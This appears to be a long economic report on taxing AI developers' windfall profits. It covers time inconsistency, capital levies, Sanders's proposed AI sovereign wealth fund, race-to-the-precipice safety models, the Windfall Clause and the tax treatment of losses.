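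Those who want low taxes on innovators can accept all this and still argue that the benefits are larger. Jones cites a large literature that finds research has high returns for society, so overall underinvestment is plausible. They can also use Lockwood and colleagues' argument to support their own side. A tax on AI profits alone would make AI less attractive relative to finance or law, which would be a mistake if AI development is the more useful career.

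That reply holds only if AI development resembles other research. Frontier developers release competing models in quick succession, and part of what each spends may go toward overtaking the others rather than toward anything customers would miss. The average return on research across many industries doesn't measure how large that part is. But competition between similar models also leads to price cuts like Anthropic's, which help customers even when the models improve little.

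Innovations can also harm people who are neither customers nor rivals. Some workers may lose their jobs to AI, data centers strain local power supplies, and some people fear that a race between developers could end in catastrophe. If these harms are large enough, an AI company's profit could exceed its net contribution to society, even if it keeps only a small share of the benefits. In the 2025 letter, Altman conceded that people will sometimes use AI for harm but expected the good to "outweigh the bad by orders of magnitude," though he gave no estimate to support this.

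A more practical answer is to tax or regulate the harm itself, because a tax on profits takes the same amount from a careful company as from an equally profitable careless one. This works well when a government can measure the harm, as with power use. It is much harder for a catastrophe that hasn't happened, because nobody knows how much each company's work adds to the risk.

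## The case that investors are deterred by taxes not yet passed

An AI developer that builds a data center today will pay tax on the proceeds for years, at rates that later governments will choose. Its investors care about today's rate partly because it helps them predict later ones.

### Why investors may doubt a sincere promise

In the earlier example, a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-five chance of bringing in $600 million. Before anyone invests, the government gains by promising not to put a special tax on the quasi-rent. Otherwise investors stay away, and the country gets neither the product nor the ordinary taxes on it.

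Once the project has succeeded, the government does better by breaking its promise. The company has already spent the $100 million and the product exists, so a 50 percent tax on everything above the normal return would raise $245 million without undoing either. The government could spend the money on something worthwhile, or use it to cut a tax that discourages people from working.

Investors can work this out before they invest. The average payoff is $120 million without the tax and $71 million with it. They need $110 million to go ahead, so they will drop the project if they think the chance of the tax is more than about one in five. The government then collects nothing and the country loses the product, even though no tax has passed.

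Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The policy that is best for a government to announce in advance is no longer best for it once others have acted on the announcement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the general problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Stanley Fischer applied it to taxes on capital in 1980. Fischer assumed a benevolent government, so his argument doesn't depend on politicians being greedy or shortsighted. Elections make the problem worse, because even a government that would keep its word can't bind the next one.

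Much AI spending, such as the cost of training a model, can't be recovered once it is made. A developer will keep selling access to a trained model as long as sales cover the running costs. But developers also have to keep buying compute to train the next model, so a government can rarely tax past investment without worrying about the effect on future investment.

### How an expected rate rise distorts a cash-flow tax

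Even a perfect cash-flow tax distorts investment if people expect its rate to rise, as Agnar Sandmo pointed out in 1979. Suppose a company deducts its spending at 21 percent, the current US corporate rate, and expects the government to tax the proceeds at 60 percent a year later. After the deduction, a $100 investment costs the company $79, so it needs $86.90 back after tax to earn 10 percent. Because it keeps only 40 percent of the proceeds, the project has to bring in about $217, a pre-tax return of 117 percent.

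If the rise is only a possibility, the investor can use the average share of the proceeds that they expect to keep. With a 30 percent chance of a rise, that is 0.7 × 79 percent plus 0.3 × 40 percent, or 67.3 percent. Dividing $86.90 by 0.673 gives about $129. The same method gives these results for other probabilities:

| Chance that the rate rises from 21% to 60% | Pre-tax return needed |
|---|---|
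| 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 30% | 29% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 100% | 117% |

The earlier project that turned $100 into $130 would go ahead only if investors put the chance at 31 percent or less.

These figures are so large partly because the project lasts only one year. If all the proceeds arrived after five years, a tax increase that was certain would raise the required return from 10 to 26 percent a year, and a 30 percent chance of one would raise it to about 14 percent. But a longer project also gives governments more time to raise the rate.

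The calculation also assumes that the company can use its deductions immediately. A developer that is still making losses has to carry its deductions forward, which would protect it from part of a rate rise. If it deducted the $100, without interest, from proceeds taxed at 60 percent, it would need a pre-tax return of 25 percent rather than 117 percent. This protection applies only if the new tax lets companies deduct losses from before it began.

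A company that expects a higher rate might also postpone a project instead of abandoning it, because spending after the rise would be deducted at the new 60 percent rate. Waiting makes more sense for the owner of an oil field than for an AI developer whose rivals are about to release better models.

### The record of one-time levies

A capital levy is a one-time tax on existing wealth or capital. In theory, it is close to an ideal tax, because if nobody expected it and nobody expects another, it can't have changed anyone's decision to save or invest.

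The IMF (2013) doubts that investors would believe a government that promised not to impose a second levy. A government willing to impose a levy might also, for example, suddenly stop companies from deducting depreciation on past investments. In the IMF's view, taxes work well only when people have more confidence in future policy than the law alone can give them, so a levy is likely to be "very distorting."

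Barry Eichengreen's *The Capital Levy in Theory and Practice* (1989) examines when a government could avoid this damage. A levy need not change what investors expect in normal times if the government uses it only in emergencies that people had anticipated, that outsiders can verify and that the government didn't cause. The debts left by a major war might qualify. In practice, though, property owners resist, and in a democracy their resistance delays the levy. The delay gives them time to move their wealth abroad, and the emergency recedes into the past.

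According to the IMF, capital levies have rarely raised much revenue, and Eichengreen found only one success, in Japan after the Second World War. Occupying powers imposed that levy, so Japanese owners could do little to delay it, and investors had less reason to blame later Japanese governments for it.

O'Donovan (2021), in *One-off wealth taxes*, notes that Eichengreen's paper has been particularly influential among policymakers, and that many other surveys date from the mid-20th century. Much of the pessimism is therefore based on a few old cases, mostly of heavily indebted governments.

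A levy on AI profits would only partly meet Eichengreen's conditions. Congress could describe the triggering event in advance, and auditors could check whether it had happened. But the government influences AI companies' profits through its contracts, export controls and regulations.

### Britain's temporary windfall tax

Britain's Energy Profits Levy is a recent example of a temporary tax that grew. The government announced it in May 2022, after oil and gas prices had soared. KPMG's *Budget* (2024) reports that it raised the headline tax rate on UK oil and gas profits from 40 to 65 percent. The law firm CMS (2022) describes the first increase, which came within months and moved the end date by more than two years. Two more extensions followed:

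| Announcement | Levy rate | Headline rate | Planned end |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | 25% | 65% | December 2025 |
| November 2022 | 35% | 75% | March 2028 |
| March 2024 | 35% | 75% | March 2029 |
| October 2024 | 38% | 78% | March 2030 |

According to Tax Journal's *Spring Budget 2024 extension of energy profits levy* (2024), the government reaffirmed in November 2023 that the levy would end in March 2028, to give the industry predictability. About four months later, it extended the levy. The other main party then won an election, raised the rate again and abolished the levy's investment allowance, as a Treasury minister confirmed in Parallel Parliament's *Energy* (2025). When the levy ends, the UK government (2026) plans to replace it with a permanent 35 percent charge on oil and gas revenues above set thresholds.

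The industry says Britain has lost a great deal of investment because of these changes. S&P Global reports that Offshore Energies UK, the trade body for companies that pay the levy, claims scrapping it in 2026 would have brought £50 billion of investment to the North Sea.

The levy also made new investment cheaper for a time. Enache, in *Windfall Profits Taxes on Oil and Gas*, a critical account from the Tax Foundation, says that companies could once get relief of up to 91.25 pence for each pound of profit they reinvested in UK oil and gas. A company that got the full relief paid £8.75 of a £100 outlay. Even if the state then took 78 percent of the proceeds, the company would need to bring in only about £44 after a year to earn 10 percent on its own money. So the extensions need not have ruined projects begun with this relief. The damage more likely came from lost trust and lower profits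 on fields that companies had developed before 2022.

Other countries kept closer to the end dates they had promised. Most EU members taxed energy windfalls in 2022 or 2023, and Enache names only Spain, Hungary and the Czech Republic as extending their taxes beyond that. All three have since ended the taxes. But when war in the Middle East pushed energy prices up again, five members asked the European Commission to consider a new windfall tax. An investor could reasonably conclude that such taxes usually end but tend to come back with the next windfall.

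### Sanders's levy on AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would be a capital levy on a much larger scale. Companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centers, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics would have to give the government half of their shares. Those that also have other businesses would first have to split off the AI part. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, based on the companies' current market values.

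A company would have to pay in new shares. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, which opposes the bill, gives the example of a company with 100 shares. The company would have to create 100 more and give them all to the government, leaving the existing shareholders with half of the company.

When a company pays a levy by issuing new shares, its shareholders can't escape it by moving their own money abroad, which was a weakness of earlier levies. They also don't have to sell anything to raise cash.

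The bill provides for further payments after what Sanders calls a one-time tax. Whenever a company later issued shares, it would have to give the government an equal number free. If a company wanted to raise $100 million for a project, the new investors would want shares worth $100 million, and the government would get shares worth another $100 million. The existing shareholders would gain only if the project were worth more than $200 million. If investors require a 10 percent return, a one-year project would have to bring in $220 million, a return of 120 percent. That is slightly more than the return they would need if they were certain of a tax rise from 21 to 60 percent.

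This rule would not affect projects that a company pays for with its own cash. The government would already own half of that cash, so it would bear half the cost and receive half the proceeds, as with a 50 percent Brown tax. The same is true of projects paid for with borrowed money, since the government would bear half of the repayments through its shares. The bill would therefore favor companies that can borrow or that already make large profits over those that depend on selling shares, such as Anthropic. Paying researchers in stock would also become expensive, because the company would have to give the government a share for every share it gave an employee.

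According to Sanders's summary of the bill, the initial levy would also apply to new companies once their annual AI sales reached $200 million. Investors in a start-up would therefore know in advance that its success would be taxed, with no refund if it failed. If the one-in-five project belonged to such a start-up, the investors would keep $300 million of the winner's $600 million. Their average payoff would be $60 million, well below the $110 million they need. A company with sales just under the threshold would also have a strong reason to stop growing.

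Once the government owned half of an AI company, the public's fund would bear half of any later fall in the company's value, even though the government would have paid nothing for its shares. Sanders's office, however, says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government."

Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). He introduced it on June 18, 2026, and it went to committee the same day, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) shows. If it did pass, the companies or their shareholders might challenge its constitutionality, as the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) points out.

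The bill didn't prevent Anthropic's record share sale five months later. Investors who gave the bill a 10 percent chance of passing, and expected to lose half their stake if it did, would have paid about 5 percent less for the shares. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that discount is roughly $80 billion, but nobody can observe what the price would have been without the bill. The sale does show that talk of a severe levy hasn't stopped a leading developer from raising money. It is weaker evidence about start-ups, whose investors wait longer for returns.

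### What investors would expect after a first levy

If a levy like this did pass, its justification would give investors some reason to expect another. The bill describes AI as a public resource that gets its value from "humanity's collective intelligence." That reasoning would apply as much to wealth that AI companies create in 2035 as to the wealth they have now. By contrast, a levy to repay war debts loses its justification once the government has repaid them.

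But the government's new stake would make a second levy less tempting. If it again made a company double its shares and hand over the new ones, the government's holding would rise from 50 to 75 percent. If the levy also reduced the company's value by more than a third, that larger holding would be worth less than the old one. The first levy carries no such risk, because the government starts with no stake. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) makes the similar point that the voluntary stakes President Trump has discussed with AI companies would give the government a financial interest in helping those companies grow.

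Investors might worry more about how the government would use its votes. The directors it appointed would have to promote aims such as worker welfare and public safety, even when these conflicted with the company's financial interests. A future government could use this power to lower investors' returns considerably without passing another tax. People who want more public control over AI may see this power as the bill's main attraction, but investors would still take it into account.

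### Can a government make its promise credible?

One reply to the time-inconsistency argument is that governments care about their reputation. Suppose a government collects $20 billion a year from an industry that trusts it, and could instead take $150 billion at once and nothing afterward. At an interest rate of 4 percent, $20 billion a year forever is worth $500 billion, so the government should keep its promise. But politicians who expect to lose the next election may care much less about later revenue. If they discount it at 20 percent a year, the $20 billion a year is worth only $100 billion to them, and they take the $150 billion.

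Concern for their reputation among investors should restrain governments fairly well while AI developers still need to raise huge sums for their next models. It would restrain them least if one company captured an enormous share of all future wealth, the possibility that led OpenAI to cap its investors' returns. A single tax on that company might raise more than the government could lose by scaring off other investors, and people would most want a windfall tax in that case.

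Competition between countries can restrain governments too. In Patrick Kehoe's *Policy Cooperation Among Benevolent Governments May Be Undesirable* (1989), people decide how much to save and can then choose which country to put their capital in. A country that taxes capital heavily loses it to the others, so taxes stay low and people are willing to save. If the governments set their taxes together, people can no longer avoid a tax by moving their capital. The governments are again tempted to tax what people have already saved, and people who foresee this save less.

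By this reasoning, an international agreement to tax AI windfalls could deter investors more than one country's tax would, unless it also limited future rates. But competition between countries protects only capital that can move, so it doesn't protect a finished data center. The Sanders bill would also make it harder for companies to leave, because one that moved its registration abroad would generally still owe the tax if its management and much of its business stayed in the United States.

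A government could also write the tax's rates and thresholds into law before the profits appear. Leddy reports a related objection to the Sanders bill in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute points out that the public funds of Norway and Alaska came from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Companies drilling there could therefore know before they spent anything that the state had a claim, whereas AI companies' existing investors had no such warning.

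Enacting a tax early might even increase investment. Low taxes on AI today do little to reassure investors who expect Congress to raise them as soon as a few companies become extraordinarily profitable. With a rate of 21 percent and a 30 percent chance of a rise to 60 percent, investors need a pre-tax return of 29 percent. If Congress instead adopted a 40 percent cash-flow tax now, and this cut the chance of a later 60 percent rate to 5 percent, the required return would fall to about 12 percent, even though the current rate had nearly doubled.

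This depends on whether passing a tax would calm investors. It might settle how much the public will take, or it might show that an AI tax can pass Congress and make the next increase easier. Britain's experience supports the second view, since its governments kept moving the end date and raising the rate. Contracts and treaties might bind a government more tightly than an ordinary law can. If Congress ever passed a moderate profits tax, Anthropic's share price could provide some evidence. If the price fell by less than the expected cost of the tax, after allowing for what investors had already anticipated, that would suggest they had feared a worse tax.

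## The case that a smaller prize would make AI development safer

Some people would welcome a tax that deters AI investment, an effect this report has so far treated as a drawback. They think AI developers are racing for a very large prize while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on everyone else, so each developer takes too little care. On this view, a tax that shrinks the prize would correct for this harm, much as a tax on pollution does.

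Suppose a developer could delay a model by a month to run safety tests, which would lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. A disaster would cost the rest of the world $20 trillion and destroy the developer's existing business, worth $1 trillion. The tests are worth $200 billion to the rest of the world but only $10 billion to the developer. The delay would also cut the developer's chance of winning a $400 billion prize by five percentage points, an expected loss of $20 billion, so the developer skips the tests. If a windfall tax cut the prize to less than $200 billion without reducing the value of the existing business, the developer would run them. Making the developer pay for the damage would target the harm more directly, but no company could pay $20 trillion.

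*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) similarly argues that if all countries place enormous value on reaching superintelligence first, they will have less time to make it safe and will divert resources from safety research. Using an illustrative model, Gan (2026) finds in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that competition for the prize accounts for much of the developers' excess speed.

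### How a race reduces safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of AI development as a race between teams. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that this AI works. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

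A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the team's hostility to its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and hostility is 0.5. The leader will choose a safety level of only 0.4. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20 percent chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it gets a 40 percent chance of a success worth 0.5. Both options have an expected value of 0.2, so the second team has no reason to cut further. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would try to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1.

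The calculation is different if no team knows any capabilities, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth e times the safety level s, so the expected gain is esε/μ. With n equal teams, the team would have won 1/n of races anyway, and in those the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, the teams choose full safety.

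The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ is 2, meaning that capability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as dropping all its safety precautions:

| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
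| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More hostility never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous. According to Gan, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2026) also find that splitting the industry among more developers shifts resources toward speed. But more teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, if μ is 5 and hostility is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 to 1.3 percent.

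The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but it can be lower when all capabilities are public than when each team knows only its own. For example, with two teams, hostility of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 42 percent with public capabilities and 56 percent with private ones.

Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports on 341 participants who chose between safe and unsafe development. They often chose the unsafe option even at the highest level of risk, and those who were behind chose it more often than those who were ahead. The three versions of the experiment differed in how risky unsafe development could be, so they don't show whether a smaller prize would have made people more careful.

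### When a tax would narrow the gap

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing hostility by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. They don't discuss taxes, but in their model a tax would improve safety only if it made winning less valuable compared with losing.

Suppose a developer values living in a world with safe AI at 50, whoever builds it, and values the profit from winning at another 50. A rival's success is worth half as much to the developer as its own, so hostility is 0.5. A 50 percent tax on the winner's profit lowers the value of winning from 100 to 75 and leaves the value of losing at 50. Hostility falls to one third, and the risk in the first row of the table falls from 23 to 16 percent when capabilities are public.

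Now suppose the developer cares only about profit, and second place is half as profitable as first. If the tax takes half of both profits, a rival's success is still worth half as much to the developer as its own, so the risk stays at 23 percent. The tax also halves what the developer would lose in a disaster. The case for a smaller prize is therefore stronger for a windfall tax that only a runaway winner pays than for a flat tax on all AI profits. It is also stronger if developers have something other than taxable profit to lose.

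### Naudé and Dimitri's case for taxing AI

Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri recommend a tax in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (2020). They model the race as an all-pay contest, in which every team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Only the most competitive teams take part, so there are unlikely to be very many. Someone is more likely to reach AGI if teams can also win an intermediate prize for something short of the dominant AGI, and Naudé and Dimitri think this makes public control more urgent.

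They want governments to tax AI, which would reduce what the teams can win. They also recommend public procurement. As customers who commission or buy the technology, governments can coordinate the teams and reward cooperation.

A simplified contest shows how much of this the tax could achieve. Suppose two teams compete for $100 billion, and each team's chance of winning is its own spending divided by the sum of both teams' spending and $12 billion. The $12 billion represents the difficulty of AGI, since it leaves some chance that nobody succeeds. Each team spends $24 billion, and the chance that one of them succeeds is 80 percent. A third team would stay out unless each dollar it spent was at least 60 percent as effective as a dollar spent by the other two.

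If a 50 percent tax on the prize allows no deduction for costs, each team spends about $11 billion and the chance of success falls to about 65 percent. The third team would now need to be at least 68 percent as effective as the other two to enter. So the tax reduces spending and can keep weaker teams out, as Naudé and Dimitri want.

A 50 percent Brown tax would do neither because it also covers half of the costs, so each team would still spend $24 billion. People who want a slower race therefore need a tax that isn't neutral.

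The contest also doesn't show that a slower race is safer, because its teams choose how much to spend but not how careful to be. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, also note that Naudé and Dimitri do not discuss safety. If one AGI in four led to disaster, the tax would cut the chance of disaster from 20 to 16 percent, but also the chance of a good outcome from 60 to 48 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse the disaster is than having no AGI. Teams with less money might also cut safety spending first.

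Procurement looks more promising for safety, because a government could refuse to buy a system that failed its tests. But that is a reason to set conditions on the prize, even if its size stays the same.

### The Windfall Clause

Developers could also agree to a smaller prize themselves. Under a Windfall Clause, a company makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. Nick Bostrom first proposed the idea, according to the EA Forum's *Windfall Clause*. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) worked it out in detail in *The Windfall Clause*, mainly as a way to share the benefits of AI rather than to slow a race.

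In their illustrative version, a company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of the world's annual output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. A company that earned $5 trillion in 2060, when world output might be $268 trillion, would owe $488 billion, or about a tenth of its profit. Apple would have owed nothing in 2018, when its profit was about 0.06 percent of world output.

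Signing the windfall clause costs a company little because few companies expect ever to have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company with a 1 percent chance of reaching profits large enough to trigger the clause by 2060 and then owing $488 billion every year. Discounted at 10 percent a year, the expected cost today is about $649 million. They use the low odds of a windfall to answer the objection that the clause would discourage innovation. But if the clause hardly affects a company's plans, it can't do much to slow the company down either. The clause would start to matter for safety once developers thought a windfall was likely, and by then they would be less willing to sign.

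### When a clause makes everyone better off

Bova and colleagues add the clause to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*. Their main example has two companies, with hostility set to 0.5 and μ set to 2, and capabilities become public during the race. The companies decide whether to sign before either knows who is ahead.

Suppose both companies think a dollar given to the chosen causes is worth 80 percent as much as a dollar of their own profit, while a dollar of the rival's profit is worth only 50 percent as much. If the winner gives away half, winning is worth 0.9, made up of 0.5 in profit and 0.4 in donations. Losing is worth 0.65, because the loser values the winner's remaining profit at 0.25 and the same donations at 0.4. The loser now gets 72 percent of what the winner gets, up from 50 percent, so there is less reason to cut corners. The model gives these results:

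| Share of the windfall pledged | Chance of disaster | Each company's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 21% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |

Each company expects to gain from giving away the whole windfall because it no longer faces a 23 percent chance of disaster. The share in the 10 percent row is close to what the company with $5 trillion in profits would owe under O'Keefe and colleagues' version, and giving away that share reduces the risk by only about two percentage points.

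These gains depend on the companies valuing the causes that the pledges would fund. If they thought the causes were worthless, a 50 percent pledge would reduce the value of winning to 0.5 and of losing to 0.25. Losing would still be worth half as much as winning, so the risk would stay at 23 percent. By the same logic, how a government spends the revenue from a tax could affect a race as much as the tax rate. Spending that rival developers value would narrow the gap between winning and losing more than spending they don't care about.

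The companies must also value the causes enough to sign. In the main example, they will pledge the whole windfall only if they value a donated dollar at least about 58 percent as much as a dollar of their own profit. This threshold is lower in more dangerous races. With five companies, it is about 33 percent, so they would sign even if they would rather a rival kept the money than donated it.

Every competitor also has to join. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once all of them have signed, so that nobody can benefit from the others' promises without making one. Any developer, including one in another country, could then block the clause by refusing to sign.

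Finally, companies must believe that the winner will pay. In the example, the leader would usually prefer to leave the pledge during the race, so Bova and colleagues go too far in concluding that companies would have no incentive to do so. The leader gets 0.8 under a full pledge. Without the clause, it gets its own safety level, which is above 0.8 whenever its lead is more than 0.4, as happens in 64 percent of races. In those races, the chance of disaster without the clause is below 20 percent, so the clause holds up better in the more dangerous races, where it is needed most.

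A company that knows it is ahead may still agree to a weaker clause. Without a clause, the leader with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.4. A pledge of 65 percent would be enough to make full safety its best choice, and would raise its payoff from 0.4 to 0.87. But companies may already have cut corners by the time the leader is known.

Companies don't have to consent to a tax, and they can't cancel it when they pull ahead. O'Keefe and colleagues support taxing windfalls and say a well-designed global tax should replace their voluntary clause. They developed the clause because they didn't expect governments to agree to tax AI windfalls and share the money worldwide.

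### Who directs the money

A windfall clause could make the race worse if the winning company's executives chose where the money went. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that many very rich people have political interests, and that controlling a huge charitable fund may be almost as attractive to them as owning the money. If the clause gave half of the profits to charity, a chief executive who owned 10 percent of the company would give up 5 percent of the profits but might gain control over 50 percent. A rival who disliked the executive's politics would have more reason to win.

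This breaks the assumption that the winner and the loser value the donations equally. Suppose the winner values a donated dollar that it directs at 90 percent of a dollar of profit, but the loser values that dollar at 20 percent. With a 50 percent pledge, winning is worth 0.95 and losing is worth 0.35. Hostility rises from 0.5 to 0.63, and the chance of disaster in the main example rises from 23 to 28 percent.

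The post's remedy is for all the companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, so that the donations would go to the same place whichever company won. Its options include equal cash payments to everyone in the world, which could be hard to organize, and payments to investors in all the AGI companies, which would probably break antitrust law. Another option is to put the money in a bank account and never use it. That would keep executives from controlling the money, but it would do little for safety in Bova and colleagues' model unless the developers placed some value on it.

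O'Keefe and colleagues had already sketched ways to keep the money out of the winner's control, such as a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. When a commenter raised this, the post's author replied that no company seemed to have set up a binding trust, and that managers would have wide discretion over its design. Board oversight might not help much, since many technology founders have boards that rarely challenge them. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest letting companies have some influence over the spending to persuade them to sign. If rivals want the money spent differently, that influence could also give a company a stronger reason to race.

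## Whether the state shares losses as well as gains

People who call a rent tax neutral and people who think innovation needs high profits can largely agree about a Brown tax, because it refunds the state's share of every loss. They disagree about the taxes governments actually pass, which seldom refund losses. Refunds matter most for projects that usually fail, such as start-ups. Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues (2025), in *Dilution vs. Risk Taking*, found that 84 percent of founders of venture-backed US companies received nothing for their shares, while the top 2 percent received 80 percent of the total value.

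### A venture that usually fails

Suppose a venture costs $100 million and has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $1.2 billion and a 90 percent chance of bringing in nothing. Suppose also that investors go ahead whenever they expect to gain on average. The average payoff is $120 million, so without a tax, and ignoring interest, they expect to gain $20 million.

With a 50 percent tax and full refunds, investors get $50 million back if the venture fails and pay $550 million if it succeeds. Their expected gain falls to $10 million, but they still go ahead.

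If the state pays nothing when the venture fails, a success still leaves investors with $650 million, but a one-in-ten chance of that is worth only $65 million, $35 million less than they put in. The expected tax is the tax rate times $110 million, and the expected gain before tax is only $20 million. The venture is therefore worth starting only if the rate is below about 18 percent, which is less than even the ordinary US corporate rate of 21 percent.

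A partial refund helps less than one might expect:

| Share of the loss's tax value that the state refunds | Expected gain with a 50% tax | Highest rate at which investors break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | −$35 million | 18% |
| 50% | −$12.5 million | 31% |
| 75% | −$1.3 million | 47% |
| 90% | $5.5 million | 69% |
| 100% | $10 million | Any rate below 100% |

With a 50 percent tax, investors will start this venture only if the state refunds at least 78 percent of the loss's tax value. A project that cost $100 million and was certain to bring in $120 million would need no refund, because its investors would gain $10 million after tax whether or not the state refunded losses.

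### Taxing only profits above a threshold

A windfall tax usually exempts profits below a threshold. If the 50 percent tax applied only to profits above $500 million, a successful venture would pay $300 million instead of $550 million. Without refunds, investors would still expect to lose $10 million and would invest only if the rate were below about 33 percent.

A threshold of $900 million would leave all of this venture's quasi-rent untaxed, but the right threshold depends on the odds of success. A riskier venture with the same cost and a 5 percent chance of bringing in $2.4 billion also offers an expected gain of $20 million, but a success has to make a profit of $1.9 billion for investors to break even on average. A 50 percent tax on profits above $900 million would turn that expected gain into an expected loss of $15 million.

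Thresholds also favor established companies. Suppose the threshold is $500 million and a company already earns more than that from other products. If its venture fails, the loss cuts its windfall tax by $50 million, and if it succeeds, the company pays an extra $550 million. The effect is the same as a tax with full refunds, so the company expects to gain $10 million and goes ahead. A new company with an identical venture expects to lose $10 million.

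A government can't fix this by adding refunds to a tax with a high threshold. With a threshold of $900 million and a 50 percent refund for failures, investors would expect to gain $55 million on the average venture, far more than with no tax, and the state would lose $35 million. To refund losses at 50 percent without subsidizing ventures, the state has to tax profits at 50 percent from the first dollar.

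Progressive income taxes have a similar effect on people who leave a job to start a business. *Tax Reform and Entrepreneurial Activity* (Cullen and Gordon, 2005) compares a $100,000 salary with a business that is equally likely to lose $100,000 or earn $300,000. The founder's household has another $150,000 of income, so it can deduct the loss. With a flat tax of 25 percent, the household expects to keep $195,000 either way. With rates of 15 and 35 percent, it still keeps $195,000 if the founder takes the job, but only $186,000 on average if they start the business, because part of the loss is deducted at 15 percent while the profit is taxed at 35 percent.

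Some evidence suggests that people respond to whether the state shares losses as well as gains. *Tax Policy and Entrepreneurial Entry* (2000) uses a survey that followed American households from 1979 to 1992, and finds that people were significantly more likely to become entrepreneurs when they faced less progressive tax rates.

### The state as a silent partner

A tax with full refunds can even encourage risk-taking. *Proportional Income Taxation and Risk-Taking* (Domar and Musgrave, 1944) makes the classic argument, distinguishing the total risk of an investment from the private risk that the investor bears. If the state takes the same share of losses as of gains, the investor bears only part of the total risk.

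Suppose an investor was willing to put $100 million into the venture before the tax. With a 50 percent tax and full refunds, the investor would lose only $50 million or gain $550 million on that stake. Doubling the stake to $200 million restores the original gamble, a loss of $100 million or a gain of $1.1 billion after tax. The investor bears the same risk as before the tax, but twice as much money goes into risky ventures.

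A founder with only one company can't double the stake, but the tax may still make the founder more willing to invest. A common approximation is that the compensation people want for a risk grows with the square of the amount at stake. A founder who wanted an expected gain of $30 million to bear the whole risk would turn down the untaxed venture, which has an expected gain of $20 million. A 50 percent tax would halve the founder's stake, so the founder would want only a quarter as much, $7.5 million, and would accept the venture's after-tax expected gain of $10 million.

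Neither effect appears if investors are indifferent to the risk. Large funds hold shares in many companies, so the failure of one matters little to them, and a tax with full refunds leaves their decision unchanged. Investors also can't expand if chips or researchers are scarce, which seems likely at the frontier of AI. And if the tax takes part of the normal return as well as the rent, it makes investors poorer even on safe investments, which could lead them to take less risk.

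Without refunds for losses, a tax mostly discourages risk-taking, because a company that doubled its stake would also double its possible loss. In the model in *Taxation and Corporate Risk-Taking* (Langenmayr and Lester, 2017), a higher tax rate with no relief for losses makes companies take less risk unless they are very risk-averse.

Taxpayers bear the state's part of the risk, and many of them already own AI shares through their pensions. If AI companies did badly, these people would lose savings and might also face higher taxes or worse public services.

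### What American companies can do with their losses

The United States generally doesn't refund corporate losses. Under rules Congress passed in 2017, a company can carry a loss forward indefinitely and deduct it from later profits, but the rules make this worth less than a refund.

A loss that a company carries forward to a later tax year earns no interest. At the 21 percent corporate rate, a $100 million loss saves $21 million in tax, but if the company has to wait eight years to use it, that saving is worth only about $15 million today at a 4 percent interest rate.

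Past losses can also offset only 80 percent of a year's taxable income. Suppose a company has $300 million of past losses and starts earning $100 million a year. It can deduct $80 million a year for three years and the last $60 million in the fourth. The limit only delays relief for a company that stays profitable, but a company that makes one large profit and then closes may never use the rest of its losses.

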